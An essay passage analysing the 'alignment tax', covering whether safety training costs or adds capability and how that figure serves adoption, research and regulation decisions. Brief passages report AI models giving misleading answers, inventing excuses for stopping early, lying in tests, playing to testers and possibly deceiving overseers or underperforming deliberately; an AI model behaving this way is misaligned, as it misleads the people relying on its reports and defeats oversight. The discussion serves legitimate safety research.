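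A helpful-only model is the best comparison for measuring the alignment tax of harmlessness, because it already has the usability that training provides, but it may be a poor guide to commercial value. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from the AI research-assistant company Elicit, describes how volunteers tested a purely helpful version of GPT-4 before its release. One of them, Nathan Labenz, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. The essay concludes that this version would have been a liability for OpenAI. It could have scored higher than the public model on a test of everyday requests and still have been worth less. The test would then show a positive tax even though harmlessness had made the model more valuable.

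### Can the tax be negative at all?

Some people think that every reported bonus rests on a mistake about what the alignment tax is. Their argument has two premises:

1. The alignment tax is the best performance a developer could reach without having to align the system, minus the best it could reach while having to align it.
2. A developer that does not have to align the system may still use any technique, including RLHF.

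It follows that the tax is at least zero. Any aligned system is also open to a developer with no such requirement, and a wider choice can't make the best option worse. If T is the set of all systems a developer could build and A is the set of aligned ones, then

tax = (best score in T) − (best score in A) ≥ 0

In the invented example, a free developer would stop at the helpful-only model and score 75, so the tax is 3. If the aligned model scored highest, the free developer would build it too, and the tax would be zero.

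The argument has good support. Christiano's phrase, as Wiktionary quotes it, was the cost of insisting on alignment, which suggests a requirement. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry calls the best case "No Tax", where alignment loses no performance. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* defended zero as the minimum with the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of its actions before taking them. Checking each action's effectiveness and cost improves the agent's performance. Also checking whether the action is ethical takes slightly longer, so the ethical check has a small positive tax even though the technique as a whole improves performance.

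Another commenter applied the same reasoning to money. If a company knows a cheaper way than alignment to improve its model, spending the money on alignment carries a positive tax even if the model improves. On this view, a usability gain from RLHF reduces the tax only if the company could not have got the same gain for less another way. The essay's authors agreed that money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, but replied that an alignment technique might be the most cost-effective way to improve some capabilities.

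The first premise is open to question because the encyclopedia entry defines the tax relative to "an unaligned alternative", which excludes the aligned systems a free developer might build. If the best aligned system scores 72 and the best unaligned one scores 70, the tax is −2 by the entry's definition and zero by the first premise. The definition therefore allows a bonus, even though the entry describes zero as the best case. The proof works only if the comparison includes aligned systems.

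The word "tax" can also apply to a particular technique. Leike's formula subtracts one model's score from another's, and the unaligned model doesn't have to be the best anyone could build. A commenter on the same essay distinguished how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one from how much alignment effort reduces AI's usefulness on average. The second can be negative while the first is positive. For example, RLHF might make every current assistant more useful even if a safe and very powerful AI remained far harder to build than a dangerous one.

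In Young's geometry, the same training run can produce both a bonus and a tax. In the earlier example with safety and capability 60 degrees apart, the safest model also gained 0.5 in capability compared with the model before training, a bonus that Young calls a negative tax. A developer that cared only about capability could have used the same training to gain 1, so the safest model has a tax of 0.5 compared with the most capable model the training could have produced. Under the first premise, the tax is zero only if the developer requires no more than 0.5 in safety.

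The second premise assumes that a developer without an alignment requirement knows about the technique and tries it. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies can only choose among approaches they can see. Start-ups mostly make small improvements to whatever already works, and a company that finds a profitable alignment technique has reason to keep it secret. Let K be the set of systems that a company with no interest in alignment would think of building. The difference that such a company would notice is

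(best score in K) − (best score in A)

This can be negative if the best aligned system lies outside K. Suppose the company in the invented example had never heard of RLHF and could only think to write better prompts. Its best score would be 70, so an aligned competitor that scored 72 would have a bonus of 2.

The supporter of the argument can reply that this bonus rewards discovery and disappears once everyone knows the technique. For RLHF, this has largely happened. As *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* observes, virtually all the major companies racing to build advanced AI use it or a variant with AI feedback. A company that ignored alignment today would still use RLHF to make its model helpful, so what developers would build without alignment is now closer to a helpful-only model than to a base model. The comparison with GPT-3 was more realistic in 2022, because OpenAI's customers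 had been using GPT-3 and could still choose it after InstructGPT became the default.

The conclusion that no tax can be negative is therefore correct for an ideal developer who knows every technique. It does not contradict the bonuses that researchers have measured, because those compare two models that exist. Askell and colleagues' largest model, for example, wrote better code with the prompt than without it. But a bonus over the base model does not show that a developer gives up nothing by insisting on alignment. In the invented example, the bonus is 12 points, and the developer still gives up 3.

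## How the answer depends on what the account is for

The 12-point bonus and the 3-point loss in that example are both correct, but which one matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to replace its base model with an aligned one needs the 12-point figure, while a legislator who wants to know how much a duty to refuse dangerous requests would reduce performance needs the 3-point figure. People cite the alignment tax to predict whether companies will adopt a method, to judge whether research helps safety more than it helps AI in general, to estimate what it will cost to keep stronger systems safe, and to decide whether the law should require a safeguard. Each of these uses needs its own classification of which gains count as capability.

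### Whether companies will adopt a method

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike explains why these taxes matter to a business. Customers can easily switch between language models, so a company whose aligned model does worse on something they care about will lose them to a rival. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. A company without rivals would also hesitate to accept a tax, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay loses sales.

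Since buyers decide the matter, this account should count whatever they pay for, including accuracy and usability, and subtract whatever annoys them, including wrongful refusals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) builds this into an economic model in which a company divides its computing power between performance and safety. One number in the model sets how much safety reduces performance, and it can be negative when the market values only safe systems. For example, few people would buy an unsafe self-driving car, however well it performed.

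The effort of using a method counts too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to general capabilities. Its technique adds invented documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's training text and needs no new algorithm. On test questions with two possible actions, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, with a marginal effect on general capabilities. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones.

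*The case for a negative alignment tax*, from the software and research company AE Studio, turns this point about adoption into a strategy. It assumes that commercial pressure towards more powerful AI is too strong to stop, so a safety method that reduces performance will always be at risk of losing out. It therefore argues for methods that improve safety and capability together, ideally by so much that anyone trying to build advanced AI would have to use them, even a company with no interest in safety.

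They admit that the argument is speculative, and their evidence is uneven. Besides RLHF, their main example was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which they took as proof that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its documentation that it trained o1 this way. Another suggested training models on large sets of invented examples of good values. *Alignment Pretraining* later tested something similar and found a large safety gain with a small loss of capability, which makes adoption easier but is not a bonus.

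### Whether research advances safety more than AI in general

If the aim is to make safety progress faster than AI as a whole, a gain in general ability is an unwanted side effect, even though it can make a method more attractive to companies. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this concern the safety-capabilities balance and recommends judging research by its effect on both safety and capabilities. It warns that making models more truthful predictably affects capability, and that training on people's preferences can make models more generally intelligent because users prefer smarter ones.

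This account should therefore leave out safety gains that come with scale anyway. Suppose models usually gain one point on a safety test for every point of general ability. Method A raises the safety score by 10 points and general ability by 8, while method B raises the safety score by 4 and leaves ability unchanged. The extra ability would account for 8 of method A's 10 points, which leaves a safety gain of 2, compared with 4 for method B. A company would probably choose A, but someone funding safety research should prefer B.

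The critics of *The case for a negative alignment tax* fear that people will present capability gains as safety gains, which is the safetywashing that Ren and colleagues tried to detect with correlations. The harshest critic argued that RLHF makes alignment worse by covering up failures. The longer version of that argument, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, claims that RLHF makes AI more profitable, speeding up its development, while persuading people that alignment is nearly solved. It gives the example that the same technique can train a model to detect spambots or, more easily, to write more convincing ones. Judging individual answers as good or bad would miss the effect on society.

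The authors replied that they don't think RLHF has solved alignment or will scale. They rejected the claim that RLHF makes current models less aligned, arguing that without such training anyone could get instructions for making anthrax or bombs. They also said they don't welcome every capability gain from alignment research, only techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capability.

Their follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, compares alignment with solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 as investment grew. It lists ten papers as examples of alignment improving performance, but some of them strengthen the critics' case. One method gives a model feedback on each step of a mathematical solution, and another lets a model recombine and refine its answers to planning problems. According to the essay, both improve problem-solving,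 so counting them as alignment research makes a negative tax almost automatic.

The two sides also disagree about whether research can change how soon dangerous AI arrives. If it can't, a capability gain from alignment work does little harm, and wide adoption is a large benefit. A participant in the discussion of the follow-up essay accepted this reasoning if the timing is fixed, but denied that it is.

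AE Studio's view of RLHF has since moved closer to its critics'. The company now describes RLHF as shaping how a model behaves without aligning "the model underneath". It still wants alignment that makes models more capable, now also because, if models keep learning after release, improvement may remove any alignment that does not help them perform.

### What it will cost to keep stronger systems safe

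For this purpose, the account should include only good behaviour that customers don't demand, because the market will supply the rest. Those preparing it should also consider whether a figure measured today will hold for later models.

The 2022 comparison with early cars shows how a bonus can become a tax. At first, safety made cars useful, but later safety features made driving less pleasant, and manufacturers left out some that would have saved lives. The total effect of safety on a car's value can remain positive even when the next feature lowers it. If reliable brakes add 30 points to a car's value and a speed limiter takes away 5, the two together are still a bonus of 25, but that figure doesn't help predict whether manufacturers will fit the speed limiter.

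*The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that such trade-offs would remain, but argues that some techniques can shift the whole trade-off, so that a model is both safer and more capable at every point. The speed limiter would still reduce capability, but by less.

Safety and capability can also seem to improve together because the measure of safety is unreliable, in which case the apparent bonus from alignment is a measurement error. A model may behave well in every test because it has learned what the testers want to see, and its owners may find out only when it is powerful enough to do damage.

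This was a theoretical worry in 2022, but models have since lied in tests such as MASK. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often gave extremely misleading answers on very hard tasks. It also describes AIs inventing nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This evidence is mostly one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and the writer could not tell whether the AIs believed their excuses. It still suggests that safety scores on easy tasks poorly predict behaviour on hard ones.

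Some commenters expect an alignment tax for theoretical reasons. One argued that a highly capable agent pursuing goal A must do worse at A if it also has to serve goal B. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that developers should build the interests of others into the agent's own goals, so that there is no separate B. He thought this might even make the agent more capable, because many social skills may depend on it. His proposal would remove the conflict within the agent, but an agent that cares about nobody else may still be better at A. Whether that difference is a tax depends on whether anyone wanted A pursued at other people's expense.

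Trends from small models to large ones are also a poor guide. Anthropic found severe taxes in small models and bonuses in larger ones, while OpenAI found a small bonus that shrank with size and became a tax. Amin (2026) reports in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that truthfulness and reasoning scores conflict in small base models and rise together in large ones, though this is a single researcher's analysis of benchmark scores.

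### A tax that changes with capability

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, replaces the single figure with a curve. He measures the tax in spending instead of lost performance. If C is the total invested in making a technology more capable and S is the total that must go into safety to keep it safe, then

safety tax = S / C

Some problems are "once-and-done". After someone has found out how to build with fire-resistant materials, builders can apply the solution to ever larger buildings at little extra cost. Others, like computer security, need continual work because each advance opens new ways to attack. Many problems combine the two. If a solution costs F once and then a share m of all capability spending, the tax is

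F / C + m

Suppose F is 50 and m is 2% for the mixed problem, while the ongoing problem always needs 10%.

| Spent on capability | Once-and-done problem | Ongoing problem | Mixed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 10% | 2.0% |

The tax usually starts low, because a technology too weak to be dangerous needs almost no safety spending. It rises to a peak while the necessary research is unfinished, then settles at a lower level. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then, AI may have automated capability research faster than safety research, since progress in capability is easier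 to measure.

If he is right, today's figures come from the low part of the curve. A bonus measured on an assistant that cannot yet do great harm could still be followed by a very high tax. Leike likewise warns that current training methods will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to judge.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the amount spent on safety is a poor guide to how much that spending reduces risk. In its model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each addition of ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the danger at a given level of capability and pace of development. How fast the stock grows depends on the share of effort devoted to safety, the current level of capability and the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. Two developers with the same alignment tax could therefore face very different risks. Slowing down leaves more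 time for safety research, but part of the danger comes from operating a powerful system, and that part grows with every month spent at a given level of capability.

A very high safety tax may be acceptable if it applies only to the most dangerous actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes using specially vetted AI agents for the riskiest tasks, such as developing new AI models. If a share p of actions costs n times as much, the overall tax is p × (n − 1). At a hundredfold cost, the tax is 9.9% if these agents handle 0.1% of actions and 99% if they handle 1%, so the dangerous share has to be tiny when agents are this expensive. The plan also requires someone to recognise the dangerous actions in advance, and according to the post, it would fail if the risk were spread widely across tasks.

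Leike makes a similar calculation for AI systems that do alignment research. These systems don't compete for customers, so their performance tax matters less. If the research without any tax would cost 1% of the price of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. The argument holds only if the tax doesn't rise much with each new generation, because otherwise the taxes compound.

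### Whether a rule should require it

A company compares the cost of a safeguard with its own gains, but a legislator also has to count everyone else's. Let t be the net cost of the safeguard to the company after it has counted everything buyers will pay for, e the benefit to third parties, and r the cost of writing and enforcing a rule. If t is negative, the company will probably adopt the safeguard unprompted. A rule is worth having when

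t > 0 and e > t + r

Suppose that refusing certain requests about dangerous viruses would cost a company $2 million in lost sales, prevent $10 million of harm to the public and cost $1 million to enforce. The company would not refuse them voluntarily, but a rule requiring it to would bring a net benefit of $7 million. Buyers' gains are already included in t, so adding them to e would count them twice. If legitimate researchers lose more than the lost sales reflect, that extra loss must be subtracted from the $7 million.

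Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, want the tax system to close this gap. They argue that private companies collect the rewards of AI while society bears the risks. Their proposals include redesigning research tax credits to favour safety work, giving consumers credits for buying safe AI, and fining companies that do not comply. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues for rewarding adoption without penalising anyone, through grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts.

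Both approaches give companies a financial stake in the classification. If a tax office counted higher scores on TruthfulQA as safety work, a company could claim the credit by training a larger model. A commenter on the "clean energy" essay asked whether a government could tell safety research from capability research that companies had mislabeled to win a subsidy. A safer rule would pay only for improvements that companies would not make to satisfy customers or get from training larger models, such as honesty when the buyer would prefer a lie.

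A rule can also lower the tax. Leike's 10% is prohibitive because a rival can avoid it. If every company must meet the same standard, customers who leave one aligned model will just find another one. This works only where the rule applies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors in the US-China race are choosing to minimise the alignment tax so they can move faster. In ordinary research, skipping a safety test risks the company's investment and reputation, but with very advanced AI it could also be catastrophic for people who had no part in the decision.

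### When one improvement helps and hurts alignment

All four accounts so far assume that a safety gain is at worst worth nothing. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that it can be harmful under another meaning of alignment. They distinguish three:

- *Task reliability* means that the AI does what its developers or users want. Better performance on the task is itself better alignment.
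- *Social judiciousness* means that the AI, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- *Takeover avoidance* means that the AI does not pursue undesirable outcomes in the real world, including by hiding its aims until nobody can stop it.

Reducing a model's false statements helps with task reliability, and with social judiciousness if the model spreads less misinformation. But it may set back takeover avoidance, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation might be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming in tests. Conversely, training for better mathematics can make a model worse at avoiding unintended errors. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made more false statements than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test about people.

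Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves all three aims, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, but they think the objection that the aims rarely conflict in practice is unsupported. Their own case is also conceptual. They leave it to future research to measure how often training against false statements improves the abilities a scheming model would need.

Separating knowledge from honesty reduces the conflict. A model that learns new facts may become better at scheming, but one that only stops contradicting what it already believes learns no new facts. Someone worried about a takeover could welcome gains in honesty and treat gains in knowledge as a risk, while a customer would welcome both.

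### The same run, four verdicts

InstructGPT's scores give a different result for each decision.

| Decision | What to count | Comparison | Verdict on InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will companies adopt the method? | Everything buyers pay for, including accuracy and usability | What buyers could use instead | A bonus. Contractors preferred it 71% of the time even to GPT-3 with a good prompt |
| Does it advance safety more than AI in general? | Changes in general ability, and safety gains that scale would not bring | The untrained model and larger models | Probably yes in 2022 if truthfulness counts, but unclear if larger models would have become truthful anyway |
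| What will it cost to keep stronger systems safe? | Only behaviour no customer demands | A helpful-only model of similar strength | No estimate, because OpenAI did not train it to refuse |
| Should a rule require it? | The result for buyers plus the effect on third parties | What companies would do without a rule | No rule needed for its usability. The effect on others was mixed |

The second verdict is the least certain. General ability hardly changed, so it could explain only a few of the 43.8 points gained on TruthfulQA. But later models became more truthful as they grew, so RLHF may have brought forward a gain that would have come anyway. RLHF also made AI more useful to customers, which a critic would count as speeding up the whole industry.

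The effect in the last row is mixed because InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and more toxic text when asked to be biased.

Readers of papers from 2026 still have to work out which of these questions a tax answers. Sun and colleagues compare the safety-trained model with the pretrained one, so their figure can include the effects of several stages of training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Further training for helpfulness lowered its average on five capability tests by 5.35 points and raised its alignment score by 3.76. One of the five tests measures how well the model follows instructions. Without that test, the loss would be 4.2 points, which readers can calculate only because the paper prints every score.

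A report of an alignment tax should therefore disclose:

- the decision that the figure is meant to inform, and what "alignment" means in it
- the comparison model, its earlier training and the effort spent on prompting it
- every capability test and its score, from a list fixed before training
- where truthfulness, refusals and usability are entered, with no gain on both sides
- the alignment gained, and the share of questions refused separately from accuracy on the rest
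- the sizes of model tested, and whether the tax rose or fell with size
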